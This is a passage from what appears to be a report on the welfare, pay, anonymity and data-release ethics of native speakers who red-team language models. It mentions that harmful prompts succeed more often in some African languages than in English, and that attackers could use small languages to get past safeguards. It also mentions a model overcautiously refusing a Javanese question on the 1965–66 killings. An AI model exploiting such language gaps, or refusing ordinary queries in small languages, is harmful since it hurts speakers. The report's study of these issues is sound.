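None of the red-teaming projects above compared people with and without a particular protection. Kim and colleagues used several protections together, including live monitoring, a break with a breathing exercise, and debriefing. But participants answered the final questionnaires before the break, so the study can't show whether the break or the debriefing helped. The case for most protections therefore rests on workers' opinions, research on other groups and common sense.

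Warnings are the most common protection, but projects handle them inconsistently. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, reports that they lack standard workflows or clear guidance on disclosing risk. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and Yang (2025) worked with task designers, crowdworkers and platform representatives on better warnings, and found tensions between protecting workers and meeting the needs of task designers and platforms. One participant in the AURA workshops had felt fully aware of what the job involved, but called their team's current job advertisement "absurdly vague".

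A content warning helps someone decide whether to take the job, but it probably does little to make the material less distressing. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes*, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) pooled experiments and found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand and didn't reduce their distress at the material itself. The experiments weren't about paid red-teaming, but they are a good reason not to treat a warning as sufficient protection.

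If contributors can opt out of topics, they can act on a warning. Ganguli and colleagues told crowdworkers to attempt only attacks within their own risk tolerance, and Tattle's experts voted on their second topic. But voting can leave the minority with the subject they most wanted to avoid. It is better for each person to tick the topics they will accept, without giving reasons, because a refusal to write about rape can reveal something private. In a team of five, an opt-out may leave nobody to cover a topic. The developer should then accept the gap in the test and report it.

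Time limits have some indirect support. In the AURA survey, people who spent more hours a week with harmful content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Both correlations are moderate, and people with the longest hours may also have had the worst material or the most demanding employers. Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on such content, in stretches of an hour and a half, while most respondents overall spent 30 to 40 hours a week. No study here identifies a safe limit. Contributors' wish to continue is not a reliable guide, since most of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted a longer session despite the rise in distress.

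Spacing sessions out is easy, and Tattle's experience suggests that it may help. Tattle held its three workshops on hate a week apart, but fitted the three on sex-related crimes into twelve days. It attributes their greater impact to both the topic and the short time frame. Because both changed together, it is impossible to tell how much the spacing mattered. Shorter gaps are worth avoiding anyway, because they left Tattle less time to review the prompts and improve the next workshop.

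Working in groups lets contributors talk to people who have seen the same material. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, although people who are coping well may find it easier to talk. A red-teamer in the AURA study valued group therapy because others had similar experiences. But a group can expose its members to more abuse. One worker in the AURA study described being affected by the content on colleagues' screens, and compared seeking comfort at home to giving loved ones "second-hand smoke". In a small community, people may be unwilling to discuss sexual violence in front of a relative. Contributors should be able to choose whom they work with, or to work alone and join the others afterwards.

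When Kim and colleagues debriefed participants, they explained the purpose of the study, told them that discomfort was a natural response and gave them details of free counselling. For debriefing, Pendse and colleagues also recommend "de-roling", a practice from the theatre in which actors deliberately separate themselves from a character. A red-teamer might use a different computer account for attacks, or think of the attacker as a separate person. This is sensible, but Pendse and colleagues cite no trial of it among red-teamers.

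Developers should be more careful with compulsory sessions in which people relive what upset them. *Psychological Debriefing for Preventing Post Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed trials of single-session debriefing after traumatic events, found no evidence that it prevented PTSD, and advised against making it compulsory. The trials involved events such as accidents, so they aren't evidence against a voluntary chat at the end of a red-teaming session.

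The evidence on paid counselling is also mixed. Pendse and colleagues cite research on moderators in which the availability of mental health services was associated with lower distress, but using them was not. Counselling may still help, since the most distressed people are probably the most likely to seek it. Tattle had set money aside for support from the start, but told the experts about the offer only at the end of the workshops. It should have made the offer before the first one. Its provider was an Indian mental health organisation whose members had also taken part as experts. They would have understood the material, but some experts may have preferred a counsellor who hadn't been in the room.

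The resources that Rastogi and colleagues cite for PLACES include a trauma toolkit from a US government website. Tattle's experts criticised a chatbot for referring Indian users to services abroad, and a student in Kano would have similar trouble with American services. For a small language, the developer could pay for a counsellor of the contributor's choice, including one outside the community, and keep the offer open for some months after the work ends. Any confidentiality agreement should state that contributors may discuss how the work affected them with a counsellor, a doctor or their family.

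Machine-written drafts can spare contributors from inventing the abuse, which is partly why Azime and colleagues used Grok 3 to write the AfriGuard prompts. A red-teamer in the AURA study who used a prepared list of prompts found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." Such drafts probably reduce the guilt of authorship more than the strain of exposure, since somebody still has to read the results. Correcting a draft can also bring some of the authorship back, because a translator who finds the right word for a clumsy insult has helped to write it.

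Pendse and colleagues expect automation to handle the familiar attacks and leave people to look for material so unusual or disturbing that models have seen little of it. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will then spend less on protecting the few people who remain. In a small language, the same five speakers may do all of this work, so a developer that saves money by automating the drafts should spend some of it on shorter shifts and counselling for them.

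## What contributors are paid and what would be fair

Some projects pay native speakers by the prompt and others by the hour, the workshop or the term, so the table converts pay from three projects to an hourly rate for comparison. Rates marked "if" use a guessed working time because the researchers didn't report it.

| Work | Published pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| TukaBench: correcting a translated prompt | $0.50 per prompt | $5.00–7.50 |
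| TukaBench: correcting a prompt and adapting it to local culture | $0.50 per prompt | $3.00–4.29 |
| TukaBench: checking a prompt that mixes two languages | $0.40 per prompt | $9.60 if each takes 2.5 minutes |
| TukaBench: rating an answer | $0.20 per answer | $6.00 if each takes 2 minutes |
| PLACES: finding harmful images | $120–150 per person on average | $2.50–3.13 if students work 4 hours a week |
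| SEA-SafeguardBench: writing, translating and labelling | $18 per hour | $18 |

The first two rows use the times that Akinode and colleagues report, 4–6 minutes for a plain correction and 7–10 minutes for one with cultural adaptation. Translators earned $0.50 for either. At the midpoints of those ranges, they earned $6.00 an hour for plain corrections and $3.53 for adaptations, about 40% less for the work that needed the most local knowledge. Paying $0.85 for each adapted prompt would have made the hourly rates equal.

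The two translators for each language also did different amounts of this work. One received $171.50 for adapting 343 prompts, which would take 40–57 hours at the reported speeds. The other received $175 for 350 prompts, but 200 of them needed only a plain correction, so the job would take 31–45 hours.

Akinode and colleagues say they set the rates in conversation with the freelancers and that the rates matched what the freelancers quoted for skilled language work. This is some evidence that the rates were fair, because a translator in Addis Ababa knows the local price of translation better than a researcher in Montreal. But anyone who quotes a price per prompt has to guess how long a prompt will take, and a translator used to ordinary documents may not have expected to spend ten minutes finding a local equivalent for a foreign scam.

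The PLACES figure is harder to interpret because the payments went to the universities. Rastogi and colleagues report an average of $120–150 for each participant and supervisor, but a student may have received more or less. If each of the 524 known submitters received the average, the 26,139 submissions cost about $2.40–3.00 each. The number of students may be higher, because 58% of the records from Karnataka lack a submitter's identity. With 60 more students, the range would be $2.68–3.35.

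Students also did more work than their submissions show, because they submitted only the images that seemed harmful. A student who tried five prompts to find one failure would have looked at 60 images for that $2.40–3.00.

For SEA-SafeguardBench, Tasawong and colleagues paid 50 university students $18 an hour, which they describe as higher than usual. At that wage, a prompt that took 8.5 minutes to adapt would cost $2.55, about five times the TukaBench rate. The cost of living may explain some of the difference, but skill probably doesn't, since all the TukaBench translators had degrees and the researchers had selected them for experience.

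Rashid and colleagues list "fair compensation" among the rewards for the professionals who wrote queries for Amplify, and say that the app adjusts pay by region. They give no rate in their discussion of rewards, and without an amount and a number of hours, a reader can't judge whether the pay was fair.

### The hours that a piece rate leaves out

A rate per prompt pays only for finished prompts. The contributor's real hourly wage, $w$, also depends on the time they spend on everything else:

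$$w = \frac{pn}{tn + u}$$

Here $p$ is the pay per prompt, $n$ is the number of prompts, $t$ is the hours each one takes, and $u$ is the unpaid hours. For the translator who adapted 343 prompts, $p$ is $0.50 and $t$ is about 8.5 minutes, so the wage is $3.53 an hour if $u$ is zero and $2.93 with ten unpaid hours.

Ten hours is an invented figure, but it would be easy to reach over a four-week job. Translators had to read a written guide and wait for answers to their questions. If a spot check found problems, they also had to revise the batch before continuing, and the researchers mention no extra pay for this. Some freelancing websites also take a fee from each payment.

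Recovery is usually unpaid too. A contributor who has just spent an hour on descriptions of rape may need to stop for the afternoon. An hourly contract at least allows a short paid break, but on a piece rate every break costs them money, which discourages the rest that the project's own guidelines may recommend. Piece rates also reward raters for quickly choosing the obvious label, when it is the hard cases that need a native speaker.

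Tasawong and colleagues paid applicants for SEA-SafeguardBench to label ten trial samples, even if they failed, which was good practice. In the Amplify pilot, 104 of the people who went through the training wrote none of the data. A fair project would pay them for that time too. This matters more in a small community, because the next developer will probably need to approach the same people. Tattle's experts received a fee for each workshop, which had the advantage of covering the time they spent discussing definitions as well as writing prompts.

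Hourly pay is hard to verify because the developer can't see how long a remote contributor works. Some freelancing websites track this by taking screenshots while the person works. That is intrusive in any job, and in red-teaming it also creates another copy of the abusive material with the contributor's name attached. A better method is to time a sample of the work, set the piece rate so that a typical contributor earns the intended hourly wage, and top up the pay of anyone whose batch takes unusually long.

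Fair pay would not be expensive. At the published rates, all the translation, mixed-language checking and rating for TukaBench comes to about $4,150. Paying the translators $10 an hour instead would have added roughly $2,500–4,700. A university team might struggle to find that much. To save money, Azime and colleagues, who built AfriGuard, tested paid models with only one wording of each instruction, rather than the five they used for other models. Companies often give such teams credits, which cover questions to a chatbot but not the wages of the person who translates them. A company that gives $5,000 in credits could give the same amount for wages.

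### Between the AI company and the contributor

Contributors often work for an intermediary, which makes it harder to find out what they earn. The best-documented example is from Kenya. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text describing sexual abuse, violence and hate. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, but the workers in Nairobi took home $1.32 to $2.00, or 11–16% of that rate.

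Sama disputed this account, saying that workers could take home up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and the salaries of managers and quality checkers. The difference is not all profit, because an intermediary has real costs, and some of them, such as counselling, benefit the workers. But even at $3.74, the worker would have received only 30% of what the client paid.

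Red-teaming projects such as TukaBench and PLACES have shorter payment chains, with only a freelancing website or a university between the project and its contributors. In the Amplify pilot, contributors requested payment through an app that issued them a payment token. Each arrangement gives somebody a chance to keep part of the money, lawfully or not. The risk is probably greatest in a small community that depends on one trusted go-between, because the people who could complain may need that person for their next job.

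A developer can reduce this risk by writing a minimum take-home wage into the contract, telling contributors what it is in their own language, and asking a sample of them what they received. Publishing only the price paid to the intermediary doesn't help much, as the Kenyan case shows. The developer also needs to pay promptly, because an intermediary that waits three months for its money may make the contributors wait too.

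### What the law requires

After the reports from Kenya, Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. More than 180 other moderators sued separately in 2023. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the cases could proceed, without deciding whether Meta had mistreated anyone. The ruling means that foreign companies may have to answer in a Kenyan court for conditions at their contractors, which gives other companies a reason to check theirs.

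Workers have also organised. Moderators in Nairobi voted in 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union, and data labellers in Kenya later set up their own association. Organising is easier for people who share an office than for freelancers. TukaBench's Hausa and Yoruba translators, for example, had separate Slack channels and so had little chance to discuss how long the work was taking.

Minimum-wage laws generally protect employees, and people who sell translations by the prompt are usually self-employed. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has been negotiating standards for people who find work through digital platforms. In June 2025 its member states chose to draft a binding convention, which would cover platform workers whether or not the law treats them as employees, and scheduled the final negotiation for June 2026. ILO conventions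 normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, and only in the countries that have done so. Even if the members adopted the text in June 2026, it could not protect any contributor before mid-2027.

European Union member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive makes it easier for platform workers to show that they are really employees. It applies only to work done inside the EU, so it covers a Sámi speaker in Finland but not a Hausa speaker in Kano, even if a European company pays them.

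Neither measure would help much with the university projects, since a student who writes prompts under a lecturer may not count as working through a platform. For most contributors in this report's examples, the contract therefore matters more than labour law. Few freelancers could afford to sue in a foreign court over $175, so being paid in instalments as the work proceeds is safer for them than being paid everything at the end.

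### What would count as a fair rate

One common standard is a local living wage, which is enough to support a worker and their family decently from a normal working week. This is a good minimum, but people who apply it to freelancers often overlook their unpaid hours and expenses. Suppose a family in a contributor's town needs $480 a month. Over 160 working hours, that is $3.00 an hour, and the TukaBench rate for adapted prompts seems to exceed that. But a freelancer who finds paid work for only half of those hours needs $6.00 an hour to earn the same amount. They also have to cover their own computer, electricity, internet connection and sick days.

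Another standard is equal pay for equal work, wherever the worker lives. A rating in Yoruba takes as much care as one in Danish, and it is worth at least as much to a developer that has nobody else to ask. The developer can pay the Yoruba speaker a third as much only because the speaker has worse alternatives.

The objections to equal pay are partly practical. A wage of $18 an hour may be several times what a nurse earns, and a village clinic could lose its only fluent nurse to a red-teaming project for a month. Holding sessions in the evening or giving the clinic money to hire a replacement could solve this. A developer with a fixed budget might also test fewer languages, but this is a weak objection for a large company because contributors cost so little in the projects above. Within a single project, paying the same rate for every language is a reasonable starting point, provided that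 the rate is at least a living wage, adjusted for irregular work, in the most expensive place where contributors live.

Contributors might also deserve more because their skill is scarce. But even if only five people can do a job, they will command a high price only if several buyers compete for them, and there may be just one developer that wants to test a model in their language. A speaker who would otherwise earn $2 an hour might accept $3, while the developer might be willing to pay $50 rather than abandon the test. They could settle on almost any price in between, and the side that knows more about the other's position will usually do better.

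Speakers would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together, or if a community body published a standard rate. In some countries, competition law treats self-employed people who agree on a price as businesses forming a cartel, so speakers should get legal advice first. A developer that wants to be fair can tell speakers its budget and what it pays for other languages.

Employers also commonly pay a premium for hazardous work. According to Time, junior workers on Sama's OpenAI project earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. When Sama ended the project early, most of the workers moved to other tasks and lost the bonus. A serious weakness of such bonuses is that a worker who asks to stop reading about sexual abuse has to take a pay cut.

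It would be better to give the premium as paid time off. A contributor could spend four hours on abusive material and be paid for six, with the other two hours free for rest. Everyone on the project should get the same terms, whichever topics they have agreed to cover. Otherwise the person who most needs the money will end up with the worst material.

### Whether good pay leads people to accept harm

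Ethics committees sometimes keep payments low to avoid undue inducement. *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (2021) provides some evidence on whether this is necessary. Halpern and colleagues offered American patients nothing, $200 or $500 to join a real trial on giving up smoking. About 22% agreed without payment and 47% for $500.

Halpern and colleagues found no sign that larger payments made people ignore the danger. If the money had done so, people who saw the trial as risky should have become almost as willing to join as those who didn't. The larger payments didn't attract poor people disproportionately either. However, the trial was fairly safe, and $500 means more to a family without savings in Kano. The study gives a reason to doubt that good pay generally distorts people's judgement, but it doesn't rule out that some people will accept too much red-teaming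 for the money.

Low pay wouldn't prevent that either. At $3 an hour, the people who apply will tend to be those with no better option. Someone who needs $60 must spend 20 hours with abusive text at that rate, but only four hours at $15. If the harm comes from exposure, the better-paid worker may be safer, but only if the developer also limits hours, since some people will respond to a higher wage by working more.

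How the developer pays may matter more than how much. A bonus for finishing all 343 prompts gives a distressed contributor a reason to continue when they should stop. A higher rate for prompts about sexual violence encourages people to take on the topic even if they had planned to avoid it. A good hourly wage avoids both problems if weekly hours are limited and contributors who stop a session early are still paid for all of it.

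Paying a community raises a different problem. If a developer offers a village council $50,000 for access to local insults and customs, the council has to weigh what the money could buy, such as a school roof, against risks that particular people will bear. Withholding the offer because the village is poor would be insulting. But the developer could separate the money from the most sensitive request, for example by offering the same amount for a project limited to medical and financial questions. The council could then refuse to share insults and customs and still have the money for the roof.

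### Certificates, authorship and royalties

Some projects offer rewards other than cash, such as the certificates and internet data that some PLACES students received. A certificate may help a student find work in technology if employers recognise it. Internet data, however, is mainly a work expense, because students need it to load twelve images for every prompt. The project should provide it in addition to any reward.

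Amplify offered contributors certificates and credit as data authors. Credit costs the developer almost nothing and can be valuable to a university lecturer, who may need publications to get promoted. It is worth much less to a midwife or a bank clerk, and it can expose people who don't want their names attached to hostile queries. Rashid and colleagues found that senior professionals were too busy to take part easily, so they recruited younger ones, whose queries were slightly worse. They expect that hiring more experienced people may affect pay. This suggests that certificates alone won't attract the people who know most about a problem.

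Rashid and colleagues say that legal requirements may rule out paying experts directly in Brazil, so they are considering offering authorship, a recognised certificate and community-building activities instead. Before giving up on wages, a developer should find out whether the legal obstacle is a rule about research participants. Someone who spends weeks writing test data for a company looks more like a contractor than a research subject, and the law may allow the company to hire them as one. If it doesn't, the developer could ask contributors what they would find useful, such as equipment for a clinic.

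A non-cash reward can fairly replace wages when contributors could have taken the money but preferred something else, or when speakers run the project themselves and will own the results, as volunteers do in many open-source projects. In other cases, contributors should receive it on top of wages, because an acknowledgement doesn't cover living expenses.

Royalties are the most ambitious alternative. Karya, an Indian organisation that collects speech and text in Indian languages, pays its workers a minimum of about $5 an hour. It also gives them a share of the proceeds if it resells the data they made, as Perrigo reported in another Time article in 2023. The hourly minimum is important because it pays workers even if the data is never resold.

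Royalties could become more useful as machines take over the drafting, because even a generous hourly wage pays speakers very little when a developer needs so few of their hours. For the safety filter SEA-Guard, Tasawong and colleagues generated about 870,000 training samples in each Southeast Asian language and had 32 native speakers check 100 samples each, or 3,200 out of several million. If each check took three minutes, the work would take 160 hours and pay $2,880 in total at $18 an hour.

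Karya's model is a poor fit for safety data, though. Many teams release their tests free, so there is no revenue to share unless the licence requires commercial users to pay. Selling the prompts widely can also ruin a test, because developers may then train on them. A royalty would also give contributors a financial interest in spreading abusive text about their own neighbours.

The amounts are also unpredictable. Suppose a company pays $10,000 for a dataset and 20% goes to the people who made it. Fourteen translators would get about $143 each, nearly as much as the TukaBench translators originally earned. The 155 Amplify authors would get less than $13 each. To send the money, the project would have to keep a record of who wrote what, possibly for years.

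A fixed fee for each new use would avoid most of these problems. If a developer buys prompts for testing and later wants to train a model on them, it already has a good reason to ask the contributors for permission again, and it could pay them a sum set in the original contract. The contributors would know the amount in advance and could refuse. Where the prompts draw on knowledge shared by the whole community, part of the fee could go to a fund that the community controls, so that the money doesn't go only to the few people who were available to contribute.

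## How contributors and communities can be exposed

Readers of a red-teaming dataset may be able to identify who wrote a prompt even after the project has removed every name. The writer could then face angry relatives, lose a job or, in some countries, go to prison. The data can also harm people who did not help write it, because it shows where a model fails in their language and which insults hurt them.

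### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a language has 4,000 speakers, and a project publishes three facts about the writer of each prompt: an age band that covers 15% of speakers, a gender (50%) and a profession (2%). If these traits are independent of one another, the number of people who fit all three is

$$4000 \times 0.15 \times 0.50 \times 0.02 = 6$$

If the project also names the writer's village, one of six of equal size, only one person fits the description. The same age band, gender and profession would fit about 124,500 of the 83 million Javanese speakers.

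People's traits are rarely independent. If the profession is nursing and 90% of nurses are women, about 11 women but only one man fit the description, and readers can identify him without knowing the village. A project should therefore count the people who actually match, with help from someone who knows the community. Even six matches are not enough for safety, because someone angry enough may blame all six or pick the wrong one.

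A prompt can also identify its writer even if the project publishes none of the writer's traits. Rastogi and colleagues urged the students who wrote the PLACES prompts to draw on their own lives, which makes the prompts good tests but also easier to recognise. If a prompt mentions the lender who took a widow's goats after last year's flood, most people in her valley will know the widow and can probably guess who wrote the prompt.

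Recent experiments suggest how easily AI tools can identify people from text. In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and had a language model search the web for that work. Li found the publications behind six of the interviews, some of them theses with a single author. Each interview took about four minutes and cost under $0.50. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested their system on 33 of the interviews and judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six matches, based on the technical descriptions, work routines and job details that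 remained in the interviews.

Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. This advice puts a heavy burden on participants, who can't easily judge which details identify them. In several of Li's cases, the person revealed the details gradually, as they answered the interviewer's follow-up questions.

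Scientists are easy to find because they publish their work. A farmer who has never posted anything online leaves much less for a search tool to match. But many red-teamers are students, freelancers or professionals with public profiles, and a neighbour could recognise even a contributor with no online presence. Lermen and colleagues also point out that matching gets easier as the number of candidates falls. Rastogi and colleagues removed personal identifiers from PLACES but named the four universities, and they count 183 submitters in Nigeria. Someone at Bayero University in Kano would therefore start with 183 candidates and might know many of them.

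Dialect further reduces the number of possible writers, since a single word for "well" may place a writer in one valley. Where a language has no standard spelling, people's own spelling habits can be as recognisable as their handwriting. Software can use such habits too. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for possible authors and then compares writing styles, using measured features and a language model's assessment. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, report strong results in languages other than English.

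Software that identifies writers by their style may work badly in a language with almost no digital text, but a cousin who has read the writer's messages for years could still recognise them. A second speaker can protect the writer by rewriting prompts in a more neutral style before release, but this may remove the dialect words that made the model fail. If contributors speak their prompts aloud, the project should keep the recordings private, since a voice is easier to recognise than a way of spelling.

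### Why researchers want to know who the raters were

Researchers have good reasons to publish details about contributors. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of papers on language technology, concludes that readers can't judge labels without knowing details like the raters' expertise, training and language proficiency. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges projects to release each rater's labels, preferably without names, and to include the raters' social background when they can do so responsibly. If a project releases only the majority label, people using the data can't tell when one minority rater recognised a slur that two others missed.

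Collecting personal information about contributors is itself a risk. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns about asking for characteristics, such as sexual orientation, that attract discrimination in some places. It finds that asking people about their online preferences is a useful alternative for predicting how they will rate a text. Those questions are less invasive, but in a community of 4,000, the websites someone reads may also identify them.

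A small project can describe its raters as a group, for example as "three fluent speakers with experience in health or teaching", and report how often they disagreed. It can share individual labels only with researchers it has vetted. It also needs to check whether its tables reveal anyone's ratings when combined. If one table gives the average rating of all five contributors and another gives the average of the four women, anyone can calculate the man's rating.

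### What can happen to the writer

Blasphemy carries the most severe legal penalties. In 2020, a Sharia court in Kano sentenced a 22-year-old singer to death for it, according to Quick News Africa's *Singer sentenced to death for blasphemy*. In June 2026, *Nigerian man sentenced to death over WhatsApp song faces new delay* (Kumar, 2026) reported that the singer had spent more than six years in prison and that the Supreme Court had cancelled a hearing in his case. Outside the courts, the Supreme Council for Shari'ah in Nigeria urged the state government to carry out the sentence, according to Quick News Africa's *Blasphemy*.

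The Nigerian students who wrote prompts for PLACES were also in Kano. Some prompts in the full collection break religious rules, including requests for pictures of pork with a Quran. Rastogi and colleagues don't say which site those requests came from, and they report no trouble for any student. But a student in Kano who wrote something similar would have good reason to worry about being identified.

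The law differs between countries, particularly on intent:

- Pakistan's penal code allows death or life imprisonment for insulting the Prophet Muhammad, even indirectly, and the section doesn't mention intent. Nwokwu (2026), in *Pakistan Court Upholds Death Sentence For Christian Man Over Blasphemy*, reported one such ruling in October 2026.
- India's criminal code allows up to three years in prison for insulting a religion, but only if the insult is deliberate and malicious. A contributor could argue that they wanted to make a chatbot safer, though they might have to make that argument at a trial.
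- Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 allows up to 20 years in prison for "promoting" homosexuality.

The Ugandan law could distort which queries contributors are willing to test. A contributor who asks a chatbot to insult gay people probably has little to fear from the law, while one who checks whether the chatbot gives a gay teenager good health advice might be accused of promoting homosexuality. Some Ugandan participants in the Amplify pilot were afraid of repercussions if they wrote queries about sexual orientation. Rashid and colleagues discuss this as a possible source of bias, because experts may hold back from challenging social norms. The participants may also have made a sensible judgement about their own safety.

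None of the red-teaming projects discussed so far reports a contributor being prosecuted, attacked or dismissed over a prompt. There is good evidence that courts punish people for blasphemous text, that researchers can identify people from redacted text, and that some contributors are afraid. The claim that a court would punish someone for a test prompt is an inference from these facts. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the work is recent and a contributor in trouble might keep quiet.

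Contributors are probably more likely to face trouble with family, neighbours or employers than to be put on trial. A screenshot of a vile prompt doesn't show why the person wrote it. A teacher could lose parents' trust over a racist joke written for a test, and a woman who wrote prompts about sex could be in danger at home.

The project's own records can also identify contributors, even if the published data leaves out their names. Freelancing websites and messaging services, such as those that TukaBench used, may have to hand over records to the police. A project can reduce this risk by giving contributors shared accounts for testing chatbots and by storing payment records separately from prompts. Before work starts, it should ask a local lawyer which topics to avoid. It can also prepare a signed letter saying that the contributor wrote the prompts for a safety test. The lawyer should hold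 the letter, since a copy found in the contributor's house would prove that they wrote the prompts.

### Credit and anonymity

Some contributors want credit for their work, and one participant asked for this at the end of the Hindi workshops. Tattle Civic Tech's report names its experts and includes short biographies, some of which mention the person's caste or gender identity. Many of these experts are journalists or activists who already speak publicly about abuse, so the credit may help them and add little danger.

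A prompt could still expose someone other than the expert who wrote it. Two of the experts said they had based prompts on questions they heard in gender training or while working with survivors and perpetrators. A relative who knows which expert a survivor confided in might recognise the survivor's question.

Rashid and colleagues list Amplify's data authors by full name in an appendix. The list doesn't show who wrote which query, and the app was designed to hold no information that identifies participants. But readers can often guess someone's country from their name, so anyone offended by a Ugandan query could pick out possible writers from the list, most of whom hadn't written it. PLACES offers students more privacy, but they give up public recognition for work they may want to show an employer.

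It is better to let each contributor choose whether to appear under their own name, a pseudonym or an organisation's name, or to receive a private certificate that describes the work in general terms. As with permission to publish, the project should ask at the end and pay everyone the same whatever they choose. This would be difficult if authorship replaced wages, as it might under Amplify's plans for Brazil, because anyone who chose anonymity would give up their reward.

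Contributors who freely choose to be named can expose others who don't. Suppose a project reports that it had five contributors and names the four who want to be named. If only five people in the community could have done the work, everyone there will know who the fifth is. Neighbours may also wonder what that person wrote that the others didn't.

The project could publish names only if everyone agrees, but then one cautious person would deny the other four credit. It could leave out the number of contributors and what each one did, but this helps only if other people could plausibly have been the unnamed contributor. It could also credit all five on a longer list for a wider language programme, along with people who worked on a dictionary or recorded health advice. If none of this would hide the fifth person, private certificates for everyone are the safest choice. The project should explain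 this before recruitment, so that someone who needs public credit can decline the job.

### Weaknesses that others can use

Red-teaming data can also help people who want to misuse a model. Akinode and colleagues released the TukaBench prompts, code and human judgements under an open licence, and reported how often harmful prompts succeeded against different models in English and in African languages. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 13.9% in English and 32.6% in the African languages. For Grok-4, it was 23.1% in English and 9.0% in the African languages.

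An attacker could use these figures to choose which language to use against each model. The advantage is small, since anyone with a translation tool can run a similar test in an afternoon. The prompts are more useful to an attacker than the averages, especially because the team had discarded many that were easy to refuse. But developers at other companies need those prompts to find and fix the same faults.

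Software researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. This is a good starting point for language models, but it is harder to tell when a developer has fixed the problem. After retraining, a model may refuse the reported prompts but still answer others on the same subject. Some models, including several in TukaBench, can also be downloaded, and people keep using old copies that the developer can't update. A project should therefore set a publication date in advance rather than wait for a complete fix.

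A clumsy fix can also harm speakers. If attackers use a small language to get past safeguards, the quickest response is to make the model refuse more requests in that language, or stop answering in it. Lucas and colleagues describe a model that refused to discuss the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia with a student writing in Javanese, but answered the same question in English. Before announcing that a weakness is fixed, the developer should ask native speakers to check that the model still answers ordinary questions in their language.

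### Slurs, stereotypes and private knowledge

Tattle also maintains an open list of slurs and abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), which supported the work, the list has more than 600 entries, with notes on meaning, usage and severity. A browser extension uses it to hide abuse from users, and companies' moderation teams use it to detect harmful posts. An annotator of the Tamil list said that many slurs vary by city, so an outsider would struggle to compile such a list.

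Notes that help a moderator understand insults would also help a bully choose the worst one. For Hindi this is probably an acceptable risk, because people who want to abuse someone in Hindi already know plenty of insults. The risk may outweigh the benefit for a community of 4,000 people whose insults are unknown outside it. A list of those insults could teach the neighbouring majority how to hurt community members, and few companies would use it to build a filter.

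One alternative is to publish the list in scrambled form, so that software can check whether a word is on it but nobody can read it. This offers weak protection, because anyone with a 30,000-word dictionary of the language could scramble every word the same way and see which ones match. The scrambled list would also miss new spellings and word endings. For a small community, it would be better to give the readable list only to developers who have agreed to build a filter with it.

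Prompts can spread stereotypes in the same way. The Amplify queries include claims about named ethnic groups, such as one that links the Meru of Kenya with bad tempers and another about how Baganda men in Uganda supposedly avoid HIV. The writers included these claims to see whether a model would correct them, but people who see the text copied without its labels may not know that.

Publishing abusive prompts matters more when a language has little other text. Suppose a project publishes 2,000 prompts of 50 words each. At six bytes per word, that is 600 kilobytes, or 12% of the 5 megabytes of Wolof web text in the collection that Azime and colleagues consulted. If a developer collected the prompts from the web as ordinary training data, a noticeable share of the model's training text in that language would be abusive. A label in the file and a request not to train on it will help only with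 developers who look for them.

Other prompts contain knowledge that a community doesn't want outsiders to have, such as the words of a ceremony or the location of a sacred place. Contributors can often avoid writing it down. For example, a contributor can test whether a chatbot invents details about a ceremony by asking a general question and marking the answer as wrong, without supplying the correct version. If the chatbot gives the real details, the contributor should tell the developer privately, because a public report would confirm them.

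### When a government uses the filter

A government could use a filter trained on safety data to find speech it dislikes, even in a language none of its officials can read. Lucas and colleagues cite Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, which found that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. They also warn that such systems record who discusses which topics in which language, and that those records could help a state track dissidents and minorities.

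A government may need little work to turn a safety filter into a censorship tool. It could keep the examples of hate speech, add criticism of the ruling party under the same label and retrain the filter. Sometimes the original labels already mark some political criticism as harmful. Tasawong and colleagues, for example, counted "sensitive" answers as harmful, and the sensitive topics included criticism of Thailand's royal family.

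The Freedom House finding concerns online platforms in general. Lucas and colleagues give no example of a state using red-teaming data from a small language. A determined government could hire speakers to label posts itself, though a ready-made dataset would cost it less. The risk is greatest for a minority already in conflict with its government, and a licence that forbids censorship is unlikely to stop that government. A project in such a place could collect examples of threats and dangerous medical advice but leave out political speech, though the resulting filter would miss some incitement.

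### Choosing what to release

A project has several ways to handle its data, apart from the question of who should make the decision. Each protects different people:

| Choice | Who is better protected | Who is still exposed | What research loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Speakers, if developers use the data to fix their models | Contributors and the groups that the prompts describe | Little at first, but the test loses value if developers train on it |
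| Gated access | Contributors and the community, from casual readers | Both, if an approved reader leaks or misuses the data | Work by people who can't pass the review or wait for it |
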